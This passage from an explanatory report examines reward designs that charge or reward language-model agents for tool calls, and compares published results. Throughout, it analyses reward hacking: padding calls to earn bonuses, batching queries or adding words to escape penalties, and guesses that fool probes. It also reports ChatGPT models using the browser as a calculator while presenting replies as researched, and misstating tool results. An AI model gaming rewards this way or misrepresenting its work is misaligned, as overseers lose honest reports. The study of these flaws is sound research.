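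$$\text{share solved} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{solved per call} = \frac{k}{c}, \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2k}{n + c}$$

Tian and colleagues add a tiny constant to *c* to avoid dividing by zero when an attempt has no calls. The harmonic mean of the other two rewards is high only when both are high. The table shows all three rewards for a task with four sub-tasks.

| Attempt | Share solved | Solved per call | Harmonic mean |
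|---|---|---|---|
| All four solved in 4 calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four solved in 12 calls | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Three solved in 3 calls | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| One solved in 1 call | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

When Tian and colleagues rewarded only the share of sub-tasks solved, the agent made more and more tool calls, its attempts became very long, and training collapsed. When they rewarded only sub-tasks solved per call, the agent learned to avoid calling tools, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later on. When they rewarded the harmonic mean of the two, the number of turns and training both stayed stable.

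The reward for the share of sub-tasks solved neither penalizes calls nor rewards effort, since a call that solves nothing adds no reward. The reward for exact answers in Chen, Zong and colleagues' experiment didn't penalize calls either, but the number of calls grew far more under the reward for the share solved, probably because it gives partial credit. Each unsolved sub-task gives an extra call another chance to raise the reward, and since the tools contain the answers, trying more of them is a reasonable way to guess.

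A reward for sub-tasks solved per tool call is flawed because an agent can get the full reward from one call that is sure to solve a sub-task. A second call with an 80% chance of solving another lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.9. Making no calls earns nothing, so the best strategy is to solve one easy sub-task and stop.

Even with the harmonic mean, an agent can earn a higher reward by giving up on a hard sub-task. An agent that has solved three of four sub-tasks in three calls has a reward of 0.86. Solving the fourth in two more calls raises the reward to 0.89, but solving it in three more lowers the reward to 0.8.

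Tian and colleagues present the comparison as curves without final scores, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. They give figures for the 14-billion-parameter model they trained with the harmonic mean. Its accuracy on a multi-turn tool-use test from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) rose from 48.5% to 58.1% during reinforcement learning, while the number of steps per sub-task rose only from 3.1 to 3.2.

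### Comparing attempts with the shortest right one

A designer often doesn't know how many calls a question needs. OTC-PO, a method from 2025, estimates this from the agent's own attempts. According to *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), OTC-PO uses the lowest number of calls among the right answers in each group as its reference. It then combines the reward for being right with a reward for staying close to that reference.

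Suppose the right answers in a group used 2, 3 and 6 searches. The reference is 2, so the attempt with 2 searches earns the most and the one with 6 earns the least. On a harder question, where no right answer used fewer than 6 searches, an attempt with 6 is not penalized. The penalty adapts to each question, so the designer doesn't have to set a budget.

Chen, Zong and colleagues compared OTC-PO with GRPO using only an outcome reward:

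| Model and questions | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, OTC-PO | Searches, outcome reward | Searches, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multi-hop | 45.4% | 41.3% | 3.16 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, one fact needed | 55.0% | 54.9% | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop | 43.2% | 40.7% | 3.77 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one fact needed | 54.0% | 53.9% | 1.05 | 1.00 |

OTC-PO removed searches with almost no loss of accuracy on questions that need a single fact, but on multi-hop questions it also removed searches that the agent needed.

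Ye and colleagues found a similar contrast when they reimplemented OTC-PO for their own comparison. At three model sizes, OTC-PO cut tool calls by 39% to 50% on GAIA, a set of questions that call for long combinations of searching, reading files and running code. The success rate was slightly higher than before training. But with Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as average calls per question dropped from 2.89 to 0.77. Most HotpotQA questions need two facts, so an agent making fewer than one call per question must often be guessing.

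GAIA attempts probably had much more waste to remove. Ye and colleagues had a language model review 221 GAIA attempts that the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 made before their training. It judged 68% of the calls removable. In many attempts, Qwen3.5 repeated the same search until it reached the limit of 20 calls.

Both teams tested OTC-PO against their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully. But the two teams used different models and training data, and both found that OTC-PO was safe when the agent was wasting calls and harmful when most calls were necessary, as the theory would predict from its break-even charge.

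### A budget with slack

Another approach is to penalize only the calls beyond a generous budget. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate 20 software services, including a bank, a calendar and an online shop. Each training task comes with a reference list of the calls that solve it. Part of the reward is for covering the required steps, so the agent has a reason to make extra calls in case they match more of those steps.

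To counter this, they set the budget at half as many calls again as the reference solution, rounding up, and penalize only the excess:

$$B = n + \lceil 0.5n \rceil, \qquad r_{\text{effort}} = -0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\ c - B)}{B}$$

Here *n* is the number of calls in the reference solution and *c* is the number the agent makes. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two extra calls without penalty. Nine calls give a penalty of 0.25 and twelve give 0.5. A task that needs ten calls has a budget of fifteen, so harder tasks allow more exploration. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so an agent that makes twelve calls on a four-call task loses only 0.075.

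Abdelaziz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this penalty, with no penalty, and with a budget that allowed no slack. They tested it on the multi-turn part of BFCL; on τ²-bench, where agents handle customers' requests; and on T-Eval, which measures separate skills such as planning.

| Reward | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
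| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

The penalty without slack gave lower scores than no penalty on two of the three tests. A reference solution can omit calls that an agent reasonably makes to gather information, such as listing the files in a folder before moving one. Without slack, the penalty applies to each of these calls.

But the differences may be partly noise. When Abdelaziz and colleagues changed the language model that generated their training data, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that comparison as within noise. By that standard, the 6.6-point gap between the budgets with and without slack isn't conclusive either. They also don't report how many calls the agents made under each reward, so the table doesn't show whether the agents without slack explored less.

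### When agents stop using tools

Chen, Tang and colleagues warn that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search well gains little from searching but is penalized for every call, so it searches less and gets less practice. They argue this without testing early penalties against late ones.

Ye and colleagues did see an agent stop using tools, but later in training. Under OTC-PO, their agent with 27 billion parameters was making only 0.01 tool calls per attempt some time after step 300 of 500. When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 steps, the agent again ended up making no calls, and its success rate on the training tasks fell too. The OTC-PO agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters didn't collapse, but they trained the largest model with a higher learning rate, so its size may not be why it collapsed.

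One of the two features of the method they blame is the reference point, which depends on the agent's own attempts. As the agent makes fewer calls, the reference point drops and the penalty gets stricter. Lucky guesses can speed this up. Suppose a question needs three searches for a reliable answer, but in one attempt the agent guesses correctly without searching. The reference point for that group of attempts is then zero, so every attempt that did the searches looks wasteful.

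GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. Once the agent has almost stopped searching, all its attempts at a hard question may fail without searching, so it gets no signal to search again.

### Charging less on hard questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues keep OTC-PO's reference point but reduce the charge when the agent is struggling. Let *d* be the share of attempts in the group that fail, *c* the number of calls in an attempt, and *c*ₘᵢₙ the fewest calls among the right answers. They multiply each attempt's reward by

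$$d + (1 - d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}$$

Suppose a correct attempt makes two more calls than the shortest correct one. If 14 of the 16 attempts are correct, *d* is 0.125 and the attempt keeps 24% of its reward. If only 2 of the 16 are correct, it keeps 89%. This leaves the agent free to explore on questions it hasn't mastered and discourages unnecessary calls on those it has. The agent must make at least two attempts in each group without tools, so there is always some evidence of whether it needed them.

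To test the charge, Chen, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without it but kept the rest of their method. On HotpotQA, removing the charge raised the number of calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the F1 score from 54.1 to 51.2. On the MATH problems, calls rose only from 1.03 to 1.06, while accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%.

The penalty for tool calls had little effect on the easiest questions. The agent trained with the full method still made 1.01 calls per GSM8K problem, compared with 1.08 under ordinary GRPO, although the original model could solve nine in ten of these problems without tools. This may be because right answers all receive the same penalty when each uses one call. The attempts without tools should break this tie, but the method counts them as making *c*ₘᵢₙ calls. A right answer without tools therefore earns no more than the right answer with the fewest calls among the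 other attempts, if that number of calls sets the reference.

The formula also has a flaw that lets extra calls shrink the penalty for a badly formatted attempt, because it multiplies the attempt's reward of −1 by a number below 1. On the easier question above, two extra calls would raise the reward from −1 to −0.24. Chen, Tang and colleagues don't report an agent exploiting this.

Penalties for long reasoning have the same problem with hard questions. Chen, Tang and colleagues discuss two methods from 2025 that favour short right answers, GRPO-LEAD and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning, and conclude that a uniform length penalty often harms performance on problems that need long reasoning. Chang and colleagues found with their two penalties on redundant reasoning that the size of the penalty matters too. Ye and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent with a penalty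 for tool calls, and it wrote 45% fewer tokens per GAIA question than before training, although such a penalty could lead an agent to reason for longer instead.

### A budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, replaces the moving reference with a budget that stays the same throughout training. For each training task, they start with a successful attempt from an existing dataset. A language model strips it down to the essential steps, whose number becomes the budget, and lists the pieces of evidence the agent has to find. The cost of an attempt is

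$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{\text{budget}} + \text{share of the evidence not found}$$

so an exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. A right answer then earns

$$r = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1 - u)\big)$$

where γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. The tanh function levels off in both directions, so a right answer always earns between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than a right one.

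With a budget of four and γ = 1, a right answer that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 after two calls, 1 after four, and 0.62 after eight. A lucky guess without any calls has found none of the evidence, so it earns only 1, the same as finding all the evidence in four calls. A wrong guess without calls earns 0. OTC-PO, by contrast, would use the lucky guess as its reference.

CARE-PO also adds the successful attempt from the dataset to each group of eight new attempts. If all eight fail without searching, they would otherwise tie, but the ninth attempt raises the average and so gives them negative advantages. The method never gives the added attempt a negative advantage, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid it for being long.

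The user sets effort to low or high with a tag in the prompt. During training, the low setting uses a higher γ, so a call near the budget is penalized 2.25 times as heavily as at the high setting. The table shows success rates and average number of calls on GAIA. The OTC-PO result for the largest model comes from before its collapse.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
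|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the agent succeeded more often with fewer calls. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 15.6% of attempts reached the 20-call limit before training, and nearly all of those failed. After training at the low setting, only 1.4% reached it, and this drop accounts for 58.5% of the reduction in calls. However, the language model used to assess the calls labeled about a fifth of the removed ones necessary.

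None of the CARE-PO agents stopped using tools. In the 1,000-step experiment, the largest agent levelled off at about three calls per attempt. It isn't clear which part of the method prevented the collapse, because Ye and colleagues neither tested a moving reference within CARE-PO nor ran it without the added attempt. When they removed the charge for missing evidence, the 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate on GAIA at low effort stayed about the same, and its average number of calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00.

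A fixed budget also didn't always stop the agent from skipping necessary searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-hop questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% before training to 70.6% with OTC-PO and 63.2% with CARE-PO at low effort. CARE-PO's training tasks had budgets of three to five calls but came from successful attempts that used seven to twelve, so the agent practised on tasks where it could cut many calls. Most of the test questions needed only two steps, so the agent could cut far fewer searches before it started skipping ones it needed.

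## Experiments that count effort only when the answer is right

CARE-PO mostly adjusts its reward for effort among right answers. A gated reward makes this a strict rule. If O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the agent makes *n* calls, it has the form

$$R = O \times (1 + g(n))$$

where *g*(*n*) is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of how many calls the agent made. Under a gated bonus, the right answer with the most calls scores highest, and under a gated penalty the one with the fewest does. Researchers have built agents on both, for opposite reasons.

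### A bonus for searching and being right

Search engines can be sensitive to wording. An agent may look for the right person under the wrong spelling, find nothing, and need many more queries before it hits on the right one. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted their agent to keep going in such cases. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to search the live web, read pages and run Python code. A language model grades each final answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the reward before deductions is

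$$R = 0.9\,y \times \big(1 + \min(0.005\,n,\ 0.15)\big)$$

The multiplier is 1.015 after 3 calls and 1.15 after 30, where the bonus stops growing. A fully correct answer therefore earns 0.91 with 3 calls and 1.035 with 30, so padding still raises the reward, as in the invented example of a multiplied bonus. (Nong and colleagues also clip the reward to a fixed range without stating its limits. If the upper limit is 1, a fully correct answer reaches it after 23 calls.)

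The bonus is much smaller than the invented one, though, so an extra call is worthwhile only if it barely lowers the chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, a call that lowers it below about 69.7% reduces the expected reward. Extra calls also can't make a worse answer score higher than a better one, because an answer graded 0.75 scores at most 0.78 and a fully correct one scores at least 0.9. Each repetition that the system detects subtracts 0.05, as much as a correct answer gains from 11 calls.

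The training method weakens the first of these protections. Nong and colleagues use a close relative of GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation. When all 16 attempts at a question are fully correct and have no deductions, this division cancels out the size of the bonus, just as it does the size of a penalty. The attempts with the most calls, up to 30, then get large positive advantages even if the bonus is small.

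The trained agent was more accurate than the original model on all three tests of difficult web searches, scoring 59.8% against 51.1% on XBench-DeepSearch, 35.9% against 32.0% on WebWalkerQA, and 38.5% against 36.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. The number of calls grew during training and then levelled off. Nong and colleagues never trained an agent without the bonus, so the results don't show whether the bonus helped.

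Their other experiments suggest that the bonus mattered less than how they managed the agent's context, the text it can see at any moment. The main agent saw only its five latest tool results in full and averaged 54.9 calls per question, far beyond the point where the bonus stops. An agent with the same bonus that kept every result in full averaged 29.5 calls and was less accurate on all three tests. When they halved the maximum context, the number of calls fell sharply during training and the reward dropped almost to zero. That agent gave a valid answer to only 67% of the questions. The bonus could do little to keep it searching, because it earned the bonus only when its answer was right, which was rare.

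### What the bonus does to accuracy

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for a simpler tool, which crops and enlarges part of a picture. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, they trained two models to answer questions about detailed images with this tool. Their main reward is 1 for a right answer. One variant adds 0.1 if the answer is right and the model used the tool at least once.

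They tested each model with and without the tool at regular intervals during training. The tool *gains* a question if the model gets it right only when the tool is available, and *loses* one if the model gets it right only when it isn't, so

$$\text{accuracy with the tool} - \text{accuracy without it} = \text{gains} - \text{losses}$$

Qwen2.5-VL had not previously been trained with this tool. With the bonus, it called the tool more often, both on questions it would otherwise have got wrong and on questions it could already answer. Its calls corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. The chance that a call would correct a wrong answer rose only modestly. Qwen3-VL, which already knew the tool, behaved much the same with or without the bonus. Ma and colleagues don't report overall accuracy for the bonus runs, but they conclude that the bonus mainly changed how often the models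 called the tool.

Their runs without the bonus help explain why. At the start, calling the tool spoiled Qwen2.5-VL's answer on 39.8% of the questions it could answer without the tool. By the end, that had fallen to 4.4%. Under the bonus, an unnecessary call on a question the model would certainly get right earns 1.1 instead of 1 if the answer is still right, so it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of spoiling the answer is below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Such calls would therefore reduce the untrained model's expected reward but increase the trained model's. As a model learns to use a tool safely, calling it on every question becomes the best strategy.

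This would do little for accuracy. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-VL could answer 63.4% of the questions without the tool, and calling it produced the right answer on 13.2% of the rest. If extra calls on a random sample of questions worked as well as its existing ones, every 100 would gain about 4.8 right answers and lose about 2.8.

There is still good reason to want more tool calls on some questions. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong with the tool available. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 at random and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82. A bonus of 0.1 for any call in a correct answer doesn't specifically encourage calls on questions like these.

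### Charging for searches the agent could have skipped

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for the opposite purpose, to discourage searching. Its search agents tend to search too much, so it penalizes searches, but only in correct attempts and only when the searches seem unnecessary. To identify unnecessary searches, the researchers have the agent attempt each training question eight times, four of them with the search engine switched off. The table shows the penalty for a correct attempt with N searches.

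| Attempts without the search engine | Attempts with it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 4 right | Any result | 0.05 × N |
| None right | At least 1 right | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest in any right answer |
| Any other combination | | None |

Suppose every attempt from memory fails, and three attempts with the search engine reach the right answer using two, two and four searches. The first two receive a reward of 1 and the third receives 0.9. If an attempt from memory had also succeeded, the three would receive 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The penalty never exceeds 0.25 because the agent can make at most five searches.

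The agent first trains with an outcome reward alone, and the charge begins only when its accuracy stops improving. Tang and colleagues compared the result with ordinary GRPO on seven sets of questions:

| Model | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, outcome reward | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
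| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The agents trained with the outcome reward searched on every question they could have answered from memory. With SAAS, the agent built on Qwen2.5-7B searched on 46% of such questions.

The effect on accuracy varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. With Qwen2.5-7B, the number of searches fell by more than half on all three sets of single-fact questions, and accuracy changed by less than a point. But on the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA, searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96 and accuracy from 57.6% to 53.6%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 45.9%. OTC-PO also lost accuracy on multi-hop questions. The drop wasn't universal, however, since Qwen3-4B gained three points on 2WikiMultihopQA while searching less.

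Even with the gate, a charge can still discourage searches that the agent needs. When Tang and colleagues applied the gated charge from the start of training, the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%, and it searched 0.95 times per question instead of 1.13. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search well gets some of its right answers with few searches or none, and those attempts score highest under a gated charge.

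Questions also have to be reclassified as the agent learns. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they classified the questions only once, using the original model, accuracy was 42.8%.

Four attempts from memory are a small sample for judging whether searches are needed. In the invented task, where three searches raise the chance of a right answer from 30% to 70%, there is a 35% chance that at least two of the four attempts would succeed. SAAS would then treat all three searches as unnecessary. Even with that penalty, the agent would earn more by searching, averaging 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 compared with 0.3 from memory. But if it could answer from memory 60% of the time, it would earn slightly more by skipping the searches, and its accuracy would be 60% instead of 70%.

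The gate creates a small loophole. SAAS rewards answers by F1 score and applies the search penalty only if the score is exactly 1. Suppose the correct answer has five words and the agent adds a sixth. Its F1 score drops to 0.91, but it avoids the penalty. After five searches on a question it could have answered from memory, the exact answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the six-word answer gets 0.91. This doesn't work with a one-word answer, because an extra word lowers the score to 0.67. Tang and colleagues don't report an agent doing this.

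### Comparing each right answer with the leanest one

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, apply a gated penalty to agents that make dozens of calls per question. Within each group of eight attempts, they find the lowest number of calls in any right answer, *c*ₘᵢₙ, and multiply the reward of each right answer by

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{2e^{-\delta}}{1 + e^{-\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\min}}$$

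where *c* is the number of calls in that attempt. They then multiply by a second score of the same form, based on the number of tokens the agent wrote, so that it can't replace calls with long reasoning. A wrong answer earns 0.

If the correct answer with the fewest calls used four, an attempt with six calls keeps 76% of its reward, one with eight keeps 54%, and one with twelve keeps 24%. An attempt that also writes twice as many tokens as the shortest correct answer loses 46% of what remains. Because the formula uses the relative excess, an extra call reduces the reward less on a hard question that needs many calls. Four calls above a minimum of 40 reduce the reward by only 5%.

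Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate efficient successful attempts, then applied reinforcement learning using either the full reward or versions with parts removed. The table gives accuracy and average calls per question. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very difficult academic questions.

| Training | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | HLE |
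|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.0%, 13.4 | 30.9%, 65.5 | 66.5%, 24.5 | 25.9%, 27.9 |
| No efficiency scores | 78.0%, 15.5 | 33.9%, 74.1 | 64.1%, 25.4 | 28.3%, 31.1 |
| Full reward | 77.0%, 10.9 | 32.8%, 47.2 | 69.9%, 20.1 | 27.8%, 19.5 |
| No gate | 44.0%, 1.4 | 0.7%, 0.2 | 13.6%, 0.1 | 12.4%, 1.2 |

The full reward cut calls by 21% to 37% compared with training without the efficiency scores. Accuracy fell by about a point or less on three of the tests and rose by 5.8 points on GAIA, a difference of six out of 103 questions. The reduction in calls is therefore clearer than any improvement in accuracy.

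The bottom row is the most direct evidence that a gate matters. Without the gate, the agent could earn the efficiency scores with a wrong answer, and it almost stopped using its tools. Xie and colleagues describe its responses as immediate and empty, but the agent still wrote an average of 4,239 tokens per GAIA question.

The gate doesn't directly penalize waste in failed attempts, since a wrong answer earns 0 whether the agent made five calls or a hundred. But on BrowseComp, the trained agent was much less likely to reach the 100-call limit than the original model, which often did so and failed. Habits it learned from successful attempts apparently carried over to failed ones.

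### How a lucky guess becomes the standard

Like OTC-PO, SlimSearcher takes its reference from the agent's own attempts, so one lucky guess can distort it, and SlimSearcher's formula makes the distortion especially severe. If the agent guesses correctly in one attempt without making any calls, *c*ₘᵢₙ is zero, and Xie and colleagues add a constant such as 0.00000001 to avoid dividing by zero. An attempt with a single call then has a relative excess of 100 million, and its reward is effectively zero.

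If all eight attempts are right, but seven did the research and one guessed, the seven earn 0, the same as wrong answers, and the guess earns 1. GRPO therefore treats the guess as the group's only success. This follows from the formula, but Xie and colleagues don't report observing it. Lucky guesses are presumably rare on questions as hard as BrowseComp's, but Xie and colleagues suggest that many GAIA questions need no tools at all. A designer could avoid the problem by never letting the reference fall below one call, or by comparing absolute numbers of calls.

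SAAS is less exposed because its penalty grows by only 0.05 per search. If the model fails four attempts from memory and then guesses correctly on a fifth without using the available search engine, a correct attempt with three searches still receives a reward of 0.85. But the guess receives the highest reward in its group.

A reference taken from the group also misses any waste that all the attempts share. If every right answer in a group includes the same three pointless checks, the leanest one includes them too, so no attempt is penalized for them. The comparison can show that the checks were unnecessary only if an attempt skips them and still gets the right answer.

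An agent could also lower its call count without searching less. SlimSearcher's search tool accepts a list of queries, and its page reader accepts a list of addresses, but each call counts the same however long the list is. An agent could therefore halve its search calls by putting twice as many queries in each. Writing the extra queries takes some tokens, but the token score doesn't count the text that the tools return. Batching queries may sometimes be desirable, since running them in parallel saves time. But an agent that makes fewer calls hasn't necessarily searched less, and Xie and colleagues don't report the number of queries.

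### Asking whether the tool made a difference

The rewards described so far are based on counting tool calls. To encourage useful calls without rewarding empty ones, a designer can instead estimate whether a question needs a tool at all. *ToolVision* does this before reinforcement learning begins, for a model that writes code to read text in images, find or count objects, or crop the picture.

The model first attempts each question 16 times without tools. If it answers correctly no more than eight times, it makes eight more attempts with tools available but optional. A question gets a weight of 0.5 if at least two of these attempts used a tool and were correct, and at most one was correct without a tool. If exactly one attempt with a tool was correct, the weight is 0.2. The training set also includes questions that the model answered correctly 9 to 15 times without tools, with a weight of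 0. During training, a correct answer that used at least one tool without causing an error earns a bonus equal to the question's weight.

ToolVision tested the two simpler alternatives. With no reward for tools, the model's calls fell to zero while its total reward kept rising. With a bonus of 0.2 for successful tool use on every question, it more often displayed the image unchanged or rotated it for no reason, and its average accuracy over seven tests was lower than with the selective bonus. This is the clearest sign that a gated bonus can reduce accuracy as well as waste calls, at least compared with a more selective one.

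The measurement takes a lot of computation. ToolVision's final training set has 24,921 questions, of which 14,941 needed all 24 attempts and the rest needed 16. This makes about 518,000 attempts before training starts, not counting attempts at questions it discarded. SAAS measures during training, so it needs no attempts beforehand, but half of its attempts give the agent no practice at searching.

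A lucky answer can also easily make a question seem to need tools. Suppose the model gets a question right 10% of the time with or without tools, and it calls a tool in all eight attempts. There is a 57% chance that at least one attempt will be right, and one is enough to earn the question a bonus. ToolVision argues that the model has no incentive to call tools at this stage, so it would answer directly if it could. But the model has just learned to use tools by imitating examples, so it may call them out of habit. Comparing its success rates with and without tools would be a stricter test than counting successes.

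The weights stay fixed once training starts, but the model can learn to answer some of the questions unaided. It still gets the 0.5 bonus on those questions if it displays the image unchanged and then answers. The shifts that Tang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues measured suggest that this could affect many questions. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy without its tool rose from 48.4% to 63.4% during training.

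### Probing before and after each call

A question may need a tool while a particular call contributes nothing. When ToolVision builds its examples for imitation, it therefore checks every step. A committee of eight models tries to answer the question from the evidence so far, then again with the result of the latest call. The gain from step *t* is

$$\Delta_t = J_t - J_{t-1}$$

where *J* is the committee's average score. If two of the eight models could answer before a crop and six can afterwards, and each answer counts as simply right or wrong, the gain is 0.5. Displaying the same image again should give a gain of about 0. ToolVision abandons a line of attempts if a step lowers the score, or if two steps in a row add nothing.

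The committee includes small models because a crop that helps a strong model can be useless to the model in training. The strong model may be able to read tiny text that a small one can't, so a probe that used only strong models would approve the wrong steps.

The gains over an attempt add up to the final score minus the initial one, as with potential-based shaping, so an empty step would add nothing even if the gain were used as a reward. The method requires up to eight additional answers per step. A version that used less compute could take answers only from the model in training, but they would be noisier and would change as the model learned.

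An agent trained to maximize these gains could, however, guess the answer and write code that prints the guess or draws it on the image. The committee receives only what the tool returns, so if the guess is right, its score jumps even though the call found nothing. ToolVision doesn't create this incentive, because it uses the probe only to select examples produced by a separate model that isn't training on the score. The search agent BiCAA does reward such differences in score, and an agent that can put its guess into a query would have a similar incentive.

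### When there is no answer to check

All these methods assume there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For short factual questions, the designer can compare the agent's answer with a reference, but a correct guess passes that check as easily as a researched answer. A gated penalty on effort then rewards the guess more than the researched answer. A gated bonus rewards the researched answer more, but it also rewards a guess followed by 30 pointless searches.

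When the effort bonus requires a correct answer, the agent earns no bonus on questions where every attempt fails. Partial credit lets more attempts earn it. In LexiHorizon, for example, an answer graded 0.25 earns a bonus in proportion to its grade. But partial credit also rewards long searches that end in mostly wrong answers.

For an open-ended task without a reference answer, such as a report on a company's prospects, the gate is only as reliable as the model that judges the report. Even when their judge had a reference answer, Nong and colleagues had to instruct it to ignore any request for a high grade in the answer it was judging. And if a judge accepts a persuasive but wrong report, LexiHorizon's formula would raise the report's reward by up to 15% based on the number of calls the agent made.

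## Reports from systems in use

Most of the agents described so far were research models whose researchers published at least the main terms of the rewards. Companies that sell agents usually describe their rewards only in part. Three of them, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Cursor, have reported problems of this kind in their products or in the training behind them, but outsiders can't check the rewards involved.

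### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes "calculator hacking", a habit that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. For example, a model that needs to multiply two prices might enter the multiplication into the browser, then write its answer as if it had looked something up.

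To measure how common the behaviour was, the researchers took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying information. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then read one reply from each conversation, along with the reasoning behind it, and judged whether the reply fitted the definition. The sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 conversations from March 2026, and the one for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000.

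They also tried to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and graded the replies the same way. The table shows the rates of calculator hacking and two related behaviors per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
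| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Calculator hacking was rare, at about one reply in 2,800 for GPT-5.4, but roughly three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues' forecast was 21 times too low, their largest error among the 20 behaviours they tracked. Most of their largest errors remained when they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, so the cause was probably the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. They suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from ChatGPT's, and have since fixed this. Behaviour that depends on a tool may therefore be hard to detect before release unless the test reproduces the tool closely.

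The increase is more reliable than the rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that would add 10 per 100,000, nearly the whole figure for GPT-5.2. But the same error would affect both models, and the samples are large enough that chance can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may still come from changes in how people used ChatGPT or in the instructions OpenAI gave the model. For a typical behaviour on the list, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

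Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking but don't describe the reward that produced it. It could have been a bonus for using the browser, since submitting a sum is an easy way to make a call, as placeholder code was for the vision model trained with the DeepEyes bonus. A grader that preferred answers that looked researched could also have produced it, as could an outcome reward that reinforced the calls because the sums came out right. Only the bonus would make this a case of farming, and the rates don't show which explanation is correct.

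### A bonus for launching sub-agents

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published a reward that clearly includes an effort bonus. Its model Kimi K2.5 can act as an *orchestrator*, which splits a task into parts and launches sub-agents to work on them at the same time. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, it can launch up to 100 sub-agents, and paying users could try this in a test version.

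*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, gives the reward for training the orchestrator as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards launching sub-agents, and the last rewards the quality of the final result. Orchestrators tended to do everything themselves, a failure Moonshot calls "serial collapse", and an agent that never launches sub-agents can't learn when they help. Moonshot added the first term to counter this.

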